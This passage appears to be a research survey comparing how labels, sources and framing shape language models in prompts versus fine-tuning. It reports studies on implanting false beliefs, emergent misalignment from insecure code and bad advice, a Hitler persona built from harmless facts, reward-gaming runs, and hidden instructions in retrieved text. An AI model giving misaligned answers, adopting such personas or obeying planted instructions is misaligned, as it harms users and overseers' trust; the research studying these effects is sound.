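That last doubt applies to large models too, because they still make mistakes with some kinds of framing in a prompt. In *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), Truong, Baldwin and colleagues found that older models such as GPT-3 were often insensitive to negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues tested newer models with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Among cases in which the model had answered the ordinary question correctly, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated question 52% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time.

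Such questions are odd, and a model might reasonably take the "not" for a slip. They are also harder to follow correctly than the notice in the cake document. To avoid saying "Madrid", a model has to suppress an answer it is sure of, and Yoon and colleagues found that models failed more often when they were more confident. To follow the cake notice, a model only has to reject a temperature it already has reason to doubt.

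The sources cited in a prompt influence models, but not always in proportion to how reliable the sources are. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting records about an invented person or thing, each from a different kind of source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference.

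By contrast, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) found in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* that models were almost insensitive to the reliability of real news outlets. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named outlet had given a different figure. The size of a model's revision had a correlation of only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. The two studies are compatible if models treat a registry office as more authoritative than a stranger but make little use of differences between newspapers. The task also matters, since Schuster and colleagues used invented subjects, about which the models had no prior answers.

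Asking the models to rate the source first helped. Their revisions then had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but still only 0.09 with the outlets' actual reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend adding such a request to systems that search the web. Models are not normally asked to rate a document while training on it. The Llama model could identify the disclaimers on false documents when somebody asked about them, but nobody asked while it was learning to predict the text.

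These results make it less surprising that a source's credibility has little effect in training. Even in a prompt, the effect can be small, and repetition can override it. Synthetic document fine-tuning repeats a claim tens of thousands of times. A matched test would put one document from a credible source and one from an unreliable source in the prompt, then fine-tune on equal, small numbers of each.

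The effects of hedges are even harder to compare between prompts and training data. In prompts, a hedge's exact wording can matter a great deal. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy for statements with the same meaning when the negation is a prefix ("unlikely") rather than the word "not" ("not likely"). In training, hedges can teach a model how to phrase its answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that takes a model's own answers, adds hedges that match its confidence in each, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The aim is for the model to hedge appropriately while making the same assertions as before.

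That differs from learning a doubtful claim from a hedged document. None of the training experiments described above tested this, and Sutradhar and Roger used a language model to remove hedges from their documents. A test would need to measure confidence as well as the belief rate. A model that learned properly from "Some bakers suspect that cakes need 450 °F" would still recommend 350 °F, and would mention the higher temperature only as something some bakers suspect.

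## Teaching a model which labels to trust

A model may ignore a label in its training data because nothing in training has made the label useful. When Slocum and colleagues marked documents as false, each document was still written as if its claims were true, and doubting those claims didn't help a model predict any other text in the training set. Other experiments first make a label useful and then test it on new claims.

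### Random strings in place of sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with aliases, which were random strings such as "xyz". A definition linked an alias to a name and contained one of two tags, which were also random strings. Call the tags R and U. The training had two stages:

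| Stage | Definition | Question and answer in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| First | R xyz Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen |
| First | U abc Socrates | Where did abc live? UK |
| Second | R bgn Darwin | none |
| Second | U qwe Curie | none |

Definitions and questions were separate texts, so a definition could help with a question only if the model had stored it in its weights. In the first stage, definitions tagged R always agreed with the answers, so a model that had learned that xyz was Cleopatra could predict "queen" more easily. Definitions tagged U always disagreed with the answers. Learning that abc was Socrates made it harder to predict that abc lived in the UK. The second stage introduced new aliases and names but no questions, and the loss didn't favor treating the two tags differently.

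The researchers then asked about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it matched the definition, whatever its tag, so "scientist" was correct for both bgn and qwe. For aliases tagged R, the model answered more questions correctly. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from later training. They repeated the experiment 20 times with new strings and a new division of the names, so the particular strings can't explain the result.

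The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. After the first stage, the model did slightly worse on new questions about aliases with definitions tagged U than on those about aliases with no definition, so it had partly absorbed definitions that its training answers contradicted.

The two-weight model can't produce this result, because in it a label matters only if it helps predict the text that follows. Here neither tag indicates which name comes next, and the language model fitted both kinds of definition equally well during training. The tags differed only in how useful their definitions had been for predicting other texts.

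Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried tags with an ordinary meaning. They skipped the first stage and trained the model on definitions that used "is" or "is not" in place of the random strings. The model did better on the "is" definitions when they asked for the name directly, but not when they asked about things like the person's country. So the denial had some effect without the first stage, but not on questions that required the model to use the definition.

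### What the effect depends on

A model learns to use the tags only if they predict which definitions are true. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made half of the definitions with each tag agree with the answers, the model ignored the tags. As the tags became more reliable, the difference in how much the model absorbed definitions tagged R and those tagged U grew. At 95% reliability, the model relied on the tags even for the exceptions. It absorbed false definitions tagged R more than true ones tagged U, although the training set contained five answers about each alias that showed which definitions were true.

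The effect also depended on word order. It was strong when the name came last in the definition, but it did not appear on the direct questions in any other order. This agrees with the reversal experiments, since the name came before the alias in most of the other orders.

Among the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion weights and grew with size. This may be because the effect depends partly on what a model has already learned about the people. For example, a model that hasn't learned roughly where Socrates lived can't detect that "UK" conflicts with the definition. The effect can also appear without such knowledge. A tiny transformer trained from scratch on a task about lists of numbers showed a weak version, and an image classifier showed a clear one when trained on enough aliases.

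The number task also shows why the definitions have to be useful. With more training questions about each alias, the model could reach 99% accuracy on new questions, but the definitions no longer made any difference, presumably because the model could work out everything it needed from the questions.

In the second stage, some definitions had a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the names, the model did better on these definitions than on those tagged R, a result that remains unexplained. The first stage may have mainly taught the model to discount U, and R may have become tied to the kinds of question in that stage. But when the researchers trained on both stages at once, the model learned definitions tagged R better than those with the new tag, which neither suggestion obviously explains.

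To prepare a model for the notice in the cake document in the same way, developers would first train it on many claims that carry the notice, and on separate questions whose answers contradict those claims. They would then train it on new documents with the notice. How well this would work on realistic text is uncertain, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy datasets. The effect would also have to outweigh that of repetition, since Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim.

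### Gradient alignment and selective retrieval

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two explanations, which could both be right. One is that training on a definition tagged R moves the weights in a direction that also helps with questions about it. As before, let $g_D$ be the direction of weight change that makes the definition more probable and $g_Q$ the direction that makes the right answer more probable. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ on the definition changes the log-probability of the answer by about

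$$\eta\; g_Q \cdot g_D$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $g_D$ is $(1, 0)$ for either tag, while $g_Q$ is $(0.4, 0.9)$ for an alias tagged R and $(0.1, 1)$ for one tagged U. A step of size 0.5 then adds 0.2 to the log-probability of the answer for the R alias and 0.05 for the U alias, which raises the probability by about 22% and 5% respectively. The same amount of training on a definition would teach the model more about the R alias than about the U alias.

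The researchers measured these gradients after the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions. The gradients of definitions and their questions were indeed better aligned for R than for U, both by this product and by the angle between them. (The squared distance between them showed no difference or the opposite one, probably because the gradients for R were larger.)

It is less clear why ordinary training would produce this alignment. Earlier theoretical work suggests that gradient descent on small batches of data favours weights at which the gradients of different batches are similar. In the first stage, aligning a definition's gradient with those of its questions does less harm for R than for U. The tendency towards similar gradients should weaken as batches get larger, and the effect did weaken, practically disappearing when each step used the whole dataset. But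 the model's accuracy on everything else fell too, so the experiment doesn't settle whether this tendency causes the effect.

The other explanation, selective retrieval, concerns what happens when the model answers. The model may store definitions with different tags in different parts of its weights and learn to draw only on the part that holds those tagged R. It would store new definitions in the same places as old ones with the same tag. To test this, the researchers trained a linear classifier to identify the tag on an alias's definition from the model's internal vectors as the model answered questions about that alias. The classifier failed when the tag came before the alias, as in the table, but succeeded when the tag came after it.

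This difference makes sense, because the training loss rewards the model for predicting the tag from the alias only in the second order. But implicit meta-learning occurred in both orders, so the model doesn't seem to need to recall the tag when it answers. This suggests that training could make a model absorb less of a claim that comes with a notice of falsehood, even if the model can't later say that the notice was there. The evidence is only moderately strong, since a linear classifier can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

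*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the behaviour more abstractly, as the model inferring that a source is reliable because its reliability would explain the facts in the training data. This summarises the behaviour well but doesn't explain how gradient descent produces it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues make a similar point about their own suggestion that the tags come to mean "true" and "false". Nothing in the second stage rewards the model for acting on those meanings, so the suggestion wouldn't have predicted the result.

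In another version of the experiment, each question came directly after its definition, as in a prompt. The model learned to rely on definitions tagged R and ignore those tagged U, including for new aliases. When the definitions were in separate documents, it had partly absorbed those tagged U. So even after the model had learned which tag to trust, the tags seem to have influenced it more in a prompt than in training data.

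### A tag whose contents become the model's own knowledge

Sutradhar and Roger used masked tags to teach a model to trust a label in its prompt. They wanted a single model that would treat any fact between certain tags as true, because ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every set of facts. For the cake claim, the tag in a training text would give the temperature as 450 °F, and the article after it would be written as if this were correct.

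Accepting the tag makes such an article easier to predict. Memorizing the fact does too, but that helps only with documents about cakes, while accepting the tag helps with every document in the training set. This probably explains why the number of different facts mattered so much. The belief rate for new facts rose from 65% with 100 training facts to 86% with 10,000, an average of about three percentage points per doubling. Adding more documents about the same facts helped less. In a separate experiment with 40 training facts, the rate was 21% with one document per fact and 32% with 500.

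Some of this success depended on the new facts resembling the training facts, since the same language model wrote both. On claims from two public datasets, the belief rate was about 16% after training on 100 facts and 60% after 4,000. On Sutradhar and Roger's own new facts, the rates were 54% and 76%.

The training mix had to include ordinary questions with answers from the original model. When Sutradhar and Roger trained on documents alone, the model often asserted the false facts without the tag, as the two-weight model would predict.

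The trained model only partly kept its new beliefs when a user objected. After two objections, it still asserted the fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model with the fact in its prompt. A model fine-tuned on that fact alone asserted it more often than either. The trained model was weakest on egregiously false facts and on events after its knowledge cutoff. It had no other knowledge of those events, so it tended to cite the prompt as its source.

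Most of these results come from models with seven or eight billion parameters. After training, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters went along with about 90% of the tagged facts, but it expressed belief in them without citing the prompt no more than 20% of the time. It had mostly learned to follow the tag while still tracking where the information came from. This is only one model, but the result suggests that the method may work less well on more capable ones.

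### Reading the belief from inside

A model could also learn to talk as if a fact were true while still representing it as false. To check for this, Sutradhar and Roger counted words such as "false" among the ten most prominent at each layer. Just after the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for false facts and 0.01 for true ones. The trained model averaged 0.01 for both.

This is good evidence that the training changed more than the model's choice of words, but it has two weaknesses. The reading didn't predict which of the trained model's beliefs would survive the user's objections, and the training also affected statements without a tag. For untagged false statements in the system prompt, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 after training. Teaching the model to trust one label seems to have made it less likely to represent anything in its system prompt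 as false.

Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted as though the tagged fact were true and never named the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning, and 0 otherwise. They define belief in almost the same way, so one would expect a higher belief rate after this training whether the model believed the facts or had only learned not to mention the tag.

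Some of their failed runs show that the score and the belief can differ greatly. An early version of the reward gave credit for answers that referred to the prompt indirectly. The model then went along with 95% of the facts, but it still cited the prompt in most of those answers to direct questions. In another run, with a higher learning rate, the model's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing on every question, and its belief rate reached 100%.

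The best evidence that reinforcement learning deepened the beliefs comes from tests it didn't reward. After reinforcement learning, the model maintained the false fact through both objections in 55% of conversations, a modest gain from 47%. An experimenter who wants to know whether a model believes something would do better to keep at least one such test out of training.

### Two kinds of trust

Sutradhar and Roger's training changed how the model uses its prompt, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues' training changed what the model retains from later documents. This is probably because the training texts were arranged differently. If the labeled text and the text it helps to predict share a context, the model can connect them through attention without storing anything in its weights. If they are separate documents, the label can help only by affecting what the model stores in its weights.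 A developer who wants a model to discount unreliable web pages in its next round of training should therefore not assume that practice with labeled pages in the prompt is enough.

The effects also differ in size. A learned tag in the prompt could make most new false facts look like things the model knew, while one on training documents only slightly changed how much the model absorbed. The studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with the version of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment that put the definitions in the prompt.

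Keeping a false fact in a tag does have an advantage over training it in, because it does less to make the model believe in other made-up things. Sutradhar and Roger made up some things, such as a mineral called orrenite, and asked models whether these and other things were real or fictional. Models fine-tuned on a single false fact gave the made-up things a 34% chance of being real on average. The model trained to use the tag gave them 12%, and the original model gave them 1%.

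### Source and quality tags in pretraining

Pretraining involves far more text than fine-tuning, so a model has many more chances to learn to use a label there. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the source website's address before each document but did not train the model to predict the address. They left the addresses out for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on ten standard tests as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

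Random strings worked as well as real addresses, as long as all documents from the same site had the same string, so the labels, like the tags R and U, needed no prior meaning. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn which sites are useful and give them more weight, or that it may just organize what it learns by site. Only the first explanation would mean the model trusts some sources more than others.

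Putting an address in the prompt also affected the model's answers. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses in throughout training, the model averaged 50.3% without them, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. It could apparently use some of what it had learned only when an address was present.

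None of these tests measures whether a model is less likely to believe a false claim from a bad site. An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, which Gao and colleagues describe, comes closer. It mixed invented biographies with unrelated text, and a special token before each biography helped the model memorize more of them. But no false biographies competed with these, so the token marked which text was worth learning, not which text was true.

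Detail seems to matter for such labels. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that a model trained with detailed quality scores needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), an even more detailed label, a written critique placed before each text, made training up to 2.8 times as efficient. If the same holds for beliefs, a plain "reliable" or "unreliable" would be a poor label for pretraining data. That is speculative, since labels could affect general performance and belief in particular claims differently.

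In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at 5% of the positions in harmful training texts, and never in safe ones. The model learned to predict the token, and they used those predictions to steer its answers. As the model wrote, a search procedure considered several continuations at each step and discarded the half most likely to lead to the token. The developer uses this label as an output of the model, whereas sources and quality scores are inputs.

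They tested how well this lasted by fine-tuning models on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training, and then making harmful requests. A model trained with the token from pretraining onward complied with about 8% of the requests, compared with about 30% for a model trained with it only during instruction tuning.

The token probably doesn't account for the whole difference. The 8% figure matches the result for the complete method, which also rewrote harmful texts to explain their dangers and added refusals and moral lessons. Without the token, these changes to the data reduced compliance from 38.8% to 20.0%. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), found that introducing such measures in the middle of pretraining was safest with ordinary generation, while introducing them at the beginning was safest with the search procedure.

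### Describing what a label means

A developer could also try to tell the model what a label means, instead of making the label useful. Slocum and colleagues tried this with documents explaining synthetic document fine-tuning, but the model still learned false facts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* reports more success with a new token for "quarantine". Before any harmful fine-tuning, a 120-billion-weight model trained on documents in which AI systems misbehaved in the context marked by the token and behaved normally elsewhere. It then trained on risky advice with the token in the system prompt.

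Without the token, the model later gave misaligned answers to 21% of questions asking for advice and 17% on broader tests. A model given the same system prompts but not the documents gave misaligned answers 49% and 41% of the time. So the documents made the label more effective, although an ordinary instruction asking for bad advice worked at least as well.

It's less clear that the model acted on what the documents said. Other versions of the documents described harmless quirks, such as relating every question to baking, or stated that the token changed nothing. On average, these still reduced misaligned answers by about 9 percentage points on advice and 13 on the broader tests. More documents didn't always help, since the best result came from 300 million tokens and misalignment was higher again with 1.8 billion. The same recipe didn't work consistently in a 30-billion-weight model of the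 same family. In a 550-billion-weight model, it reduced misalignment on the broader tests but not noticeably on advice.

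## Harmful examples shown as demonstrations, as documents and as training data

Examples of bad advice or insecure code can change how a model behaves in general, not only what it writes about finance or programming. Some models become broadly misaligned when a prompt presents these examples as an assistant's earlier answers, but hardly at all when it presents the same text as documents. Framing can also limit broad misalignment in training, although in the clearest case the framing is a request for the harmful answer rather than a warning about it.

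### A request that makes the harmful answer legitimate

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on programming conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code that nobody had asked for and gave no warning about it. The fine-tuned models then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The standard test uses eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

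In a control dataset, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it and given a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. Models trained on this dataset did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request explains the code without implying that the assistant has bad intentions.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control and found a limit to this protection. They fine-tuned seven copies of GPT-4.1, which gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the researchers presented the same questions as part of preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Copies trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without that framing. For GPT-4o, the figure with the framing was only 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, the request in the training data seems to have confined some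 of the misalignment to similar requests instead of preventing it.

A request of this kind does two things that a warning on a document, such as the notice in the cake document, does not. It makes insecure code the expected response, since a helpful assistant would write it for a security teacher, so the model needs to change little to predict it, as with the predictive labels in the two-weight model. The request also changes what the code implies about the assistant, because the same code would be sabotage in a customer's program.

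This control is hard to compare with Enkhbayar's experiment, where warnings on insecure code made little difference, because the tests differ. Betley and colleagues tested whether the model became misaligned in general, while Enkhbayar tested whether the programs it wrote after training were insecure. A model could easily pass one test and fail the other. A fair comparison would attach requests and warnings to the same code and use both tests.

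### The form of the training text

The form of harmful training text matters too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that cause misaligned answers when artificially strengthened. They searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most, many of which were stories about villains and domination. They used these documents to make two kinds of training conversation. In one, the assistant's answer was the human-written text, tidied up in a way that kept its content and tone. In the other, a language model wrote a new question and answer, using the document only as inspiration.

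Training on the human-written text produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and about a third of the answers in that run were incoherent. Training on the newly written conversations produced up to 10.4% in Gemma 3 27B, with fewer than a tenth incoherent. (Training the same model on bad medical, legal or security advice produced 25% to 35%.) Even conversations inspired by random web documents produced about 4%, so the harmful content doesn't account for the whole effect.

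Vetter and colleagues conclude that harmful content alone isn't enough, and that the structure of the response or the phrasing of model-written text also matters. But both versions put the text in the assistant's turn after a matching question, so this doesn't compare documents with demonstrations. A villain's story might have little effect simply because it is an odd answer to a question.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the format of harmful examples while trying to keep their meaning. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as code that implemented it, and insecure code as advice to use it. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions, probably because the test questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks.

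A further measurement supports this explanation. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues calculated how far the model's internal vectors for each test question were from the average for the training data. The more distant questions tended to get less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Even "broad" misalignment therefore depends on how closely a question resembles the training text. We would also expect this from the two-weight model if more similar questions share more of the weights that training changes.

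### The same answers in two kinds of prompt

Afonin and colleagues (2026) found that bad examples from a narrow domain can also cause misaligned answers to unrelated questions when they appear in a prompt, without any training. But these prompts list questions with answers and end with a space for the next answer, so they both expose the model to harmful text and set it up to continue the pattern.

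In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented the same eight reckless answers, about either finance or extreme sports, as demonstrations and as documents. In the demonstrations, each answer followed its original question, as if an assistant had given it. In the documents, the answers appeared word for word as excerpts to consult, without the questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 test questions. The researchers repeated this with ten separate sets of examples for each topic.

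| Topic of the examples | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 |

(The last difference reflects rounding.) All ten sets showed a gap for both topics, ranging from 11 to 41 points for finance. Some test questions concerned money or physical danger, so a model might have given bad answers to them without any broad change. When Liu and colleagues left out every question close to these subjects, the rates for the finance examples were still 28.6% and 1.1%. The gap also appeared on 35 new questions with four different text layouts. It was larger there, at 51 to 68 points, probably because those questions came from a collection designed to bring out bad traits.

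Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers, and people checked a sample of its judgments. Two annotators labeled 320 answers without knowing which prompt had produced them, and a third person settled their six disagreements. They judged 31.3% of the answers after finance demonstrations to be misaligned and none of those after finance documents. For sports, the figures were 26.3% after demonstrations and 1.3% after documents. Another person checked 80 answers, mostly from the later experiments, and confirmed all 14 that Claude had called misaligned but found 20 that it had missed. The rates in the later experiments are therefore probably too low.

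### Text as behaviour to continue

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways at once, including their layout and headings. To find out which differences matter, Liu and colleagues presented one set of financial answers to Gemini in eight ways:

| How the prompt presented the answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0% |
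| Questions and answers, labeled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers from other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

Misalignment depends on whether the prompt presents the answers as behaviour to continue. The question-and-answer layout is neither sufficient nor necessary to cause it. The fourth row is also one of the clearest examples of a label working in a prompt, because calling the harmful exchanges negative examples removed their measurable effect even though they were still there.

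The instruction to continue had no such effect on its own. When Liu and colleagues replaced the harmful answers with safe ones of almost the same length, Gemini gave no misaligned answers with or without the instruction. With harmful answers and the instruction, 54.3% of its answers were misaligned for each topic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would predict this, since continuing in a harmful style means being harmful. The large effect of harmful demonstrations without the instruction is more surprising.

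Another test presented the harmful answers in the conversation's history either as the assistant's own earlier replies or as the output of a tool, a program that the model can call for information. Without an instruction to continue, misalignment was at most 4.8% for either source. With the instruction, Gemini gave misaligned answers 52.4% of the time when the finance examples came from the assistant and 44.8% when they came from a tool. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 35.2% and 1.0%. Grok's difference between sources was large, but it fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests.

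Demonstrations written out in a single message had a large effect, but oddly, real assistant replies in the history had little effect without an instruction. A model apparently doesn't continue a pattern just because it seems to have given the earlier answers itself. The design of the prompt around those answers also matters, though the experiments don't fully identify which features are responsible.

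The distinction also matters for systems that search a collection of documents before answering. In one test, Gemini answered finance or sports questions after a search that returned both harmful and safe documents. With the documents presented as evidence, 1.0% of its finance answers and 2.6% of its sports answers were unsafe. When the prompt told the model to follow the behaviour in the same documents, the rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5%. In a separate test, two kinds of instruction hidden in the untrusted text produced 40% to 56% misalignment, and a system message describing the text as untrusted evidence reduced this to zero. Liu and colleagues didn't try attacks designed to defeat that message.

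### Which models are susceptible

This gap varies between models, and many don't show it. In Grok 4.1, 10.9% of answers were misaligned after finance demonstrations, and none were after documents. Kimi K2.5 showed a weaker effect, and only for examples that stated false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either condition, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers per condition from each model. A model with a true rate of 6%, similar to Kimi's, would still give no misaligned answers in about 13% of such tests. An effect as large as Gemini's is therefore very unlikely in these three models, but a small one is still possible.

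Older open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent gap with up to 128 examples, and often refused or became incoherent. More examples didn't always raise the rate in Gemini either. It was about 40% with two to eight finance demonstrations but 8% with 64.

The effect of harmful examples seems to depend less on the model in fine-tuning than in prompting. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found that every model they tested became misaligned when trained on the same harmful dataset. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models pretrained on different texts about AI all became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. One had been pretrained on extra material about well-behaved AI, which improved its behaviour before fine-tuning but did not meaningfully protect it from becoming misaligned. A model can treat bad examples in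 its prompt as something to reject, but each gradient step during fine-tuning makes the harmful answer more likely, regardless of how the model would have judged it.

Li and colleagues report another difference between prompting and fine-tuning. After models were fine-tuned on insecure code, the harmfulness of their answers declined with distance from the training data. It did not decline this way when models were instead prompted with eight demonstrations of evil answers. But the content differed too, since the demonstrations were openly evil answers to general questions rather than insecure code. Li and colleagues also seem to have measured distance from that code, which the prompted models never saw, so there was little reason to expect the same pattern.

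### Harmless facts that add up to a persona

A prompt can change a model's general behaviour even when every example in it is harmless. In February 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B short questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as where he was born and what music he liked, without naming him. They then asked the model for its name and similar details. With about six facts, half of its answers identified it as Hitler, and with 15 nearly all did. Betley and colleagues had previously produced the same kind of change by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 90 such facts.

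The model's average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell as well. Berczi and colleagues report a drop from about 92 to 53 in their summary, but their detailed results show scores of 20 to 30 with 32 facts in the prompt. On a wider set of 38 questions, the score fell only from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 also took on the persona but still scored 70 to 80 on the five questions. Of the three open models they tested, GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant.

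The method also worked to some extent for US presidents and for the killer robot in the *Terminator* films. But putting up to 90 examples in the prompt from three other datasets that Betley and colleagues had used for fine-tuning (German city names, Israeli dishes and bird names) caused essentially no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the prompt has to point to a coherent character that the model already knows well from pretraining. This would explain the failures, but they didn't measure how well the models knew each persona. Fine-tuning on the same datasets did have an effect, which shows that models can learn a pattern from training that a prompt doesn't bring out.

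### A formula for the change of persona

The shift towards Hitler's persona is slow at first, then rapid, then slow again. Berczi and colleagues fitted it with a formula from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. This work builds on the Bayesian account of in-context learning. It treats each example in a prompt as evidence for a concept, such as a persona, and gives the log-odds that the model acts on that concept after $N$ examples:

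$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

Here $b$ is the model's starting tendency, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. The last term represents activation steering, in which an experimenter adds a vector associated with the persona to the model's internal vectors. The strength of the steering is $m$, and $a$ converts it into log-odds.

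Take $b=-4$, $\gamma=2$ and $\alpha=0.5$, with no steering. These numbers are invented. The log-odds are then $-4+2\sqrt{N}$, so the model shows the persona 2% of the time with no examples, 12% with one, 50% with four, 88% with nine and 98% with 16. The halfway point comes where the evidence cancels the starting tendency:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} = 2^2 = 4$$

Steering toward the persona would raise the log-odds by the same amount for every $N$, so this point would come after fewer examples.

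Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They showed the model up to 128 example answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath's, then asked whether it would say certain things. They fitted the formula to the model's behaviour at some steering strengths and used it to predict the behaviour at others. Across five personas, the predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.98 on average. The formula describes these transitions very well, but this is weaker evidence that the model performs Bayesian inference. A curve with four adjustable numbers could fit many gradual changes from one behaviour to another, and the formula applies to averages over many prompts.

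Berczi and colleagues propose adding fine-tuning to the same scale:

$$\text{log-odds of the persona} = \text{prior} + \Delta_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \Delta_{\text{prompt}}$$

Bigelow and colleagues studied only prompts and steering, so this is a new assumption. It implies that a prompt should have less visible effect on a model that has had more training. Suppose a prompt full of ordinary assistant answers lowers the log-odds of a persona appearing by 2. A persona that appeared 71% of the time would then appear 25% of the time, but one that appeared 99% of the time would still appear 93% of the time.

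The experiments roughly agree with this. After two passes through the Hitler facts, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and ordinary assistant answers in the prompt restored 68% of the alignment it had lost. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the ordinary answers restored 14%. But simple addition can't explain why four or eight ordinary answers made the persona more common at the earliest stages of training. Berczi and colleagues suspect that the question-and-answer format acted as a cue for the training data before the content of the answers had enough influence to counteract it.

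### Cues that work in both settings

Tags can tie a persona to a context both in a prompt and in training data. Berczi and colleagues put equal numbers of tagged Hitler facts and untagged assistant answers in a prompt. Llama then identified as Hitler almost every time a question had the tag, but stayed closer to an ordinary assistant when it didn't. Tagging the assistant answers instead reversed the pattern. Betley and colleagues got a similar result by fine-tuning on 90 Hitler facts that had a distinctive formatting instruction and about 3,000 ordinary examples that didn't. The ordinary examples have the same role as the unlabeled documents in the two-weight model.

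After this kind of training, the tag also affected which corrections worked. Berczi and colleagues trained a model this way, then added assistant answers to its prompt. When those answers were tagged, the model's rate of identifying as Hitler on tagged questions fell from 60% to zero. With untagged answers, the rate rose to 72%. Berczi and colleagues conclude that the untagged answers strengthened the association between the tag and the persona, but with about 100 answers per condition, the rise could be due to chance.

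Labels that mark examples as bad have worked much better in prompts than in training data. The "negative examples" label eliminated misalignment in Gemini, while warnings made little difference in Enkhbayar's training data. One reason may be that a model can use a label in a prompt to decide how to treat the examples before it answers, whereas training rewards it for reproducing the examples that follow the label. But the models and tests were very different, so these results can't show how much of the gap comes from putting the examples in a prompt rather than in training data.

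Including the legitimate request in training data greatly reduces broad misalignment, but none of these experiments put the same request and the same insecure code in a prompt. The request might reduce misalignment there too, because it would show the model that the earlier answers were helpful. Inoculation prompting relies on a related effect, but uses a fixed instruction instead of varied user requests.

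The source of a text in a prompt affects some models, as the experiment with Grok shows. It's less clear whether the source matters in training. Slocum and colleagues found that named sources made no difference to how well a model learned false facts, but a claim's source is a different kind of cue from a speaker in a conversation. To test the effect of the speaker, an experimenter could fine-tune one model on reckless answers in the assistant's turn and another on the same answers in a tool's output. Both models would have to be trained to predict those answers, because with the usual loss masking, a difference between them could come from the masking rather than the source.

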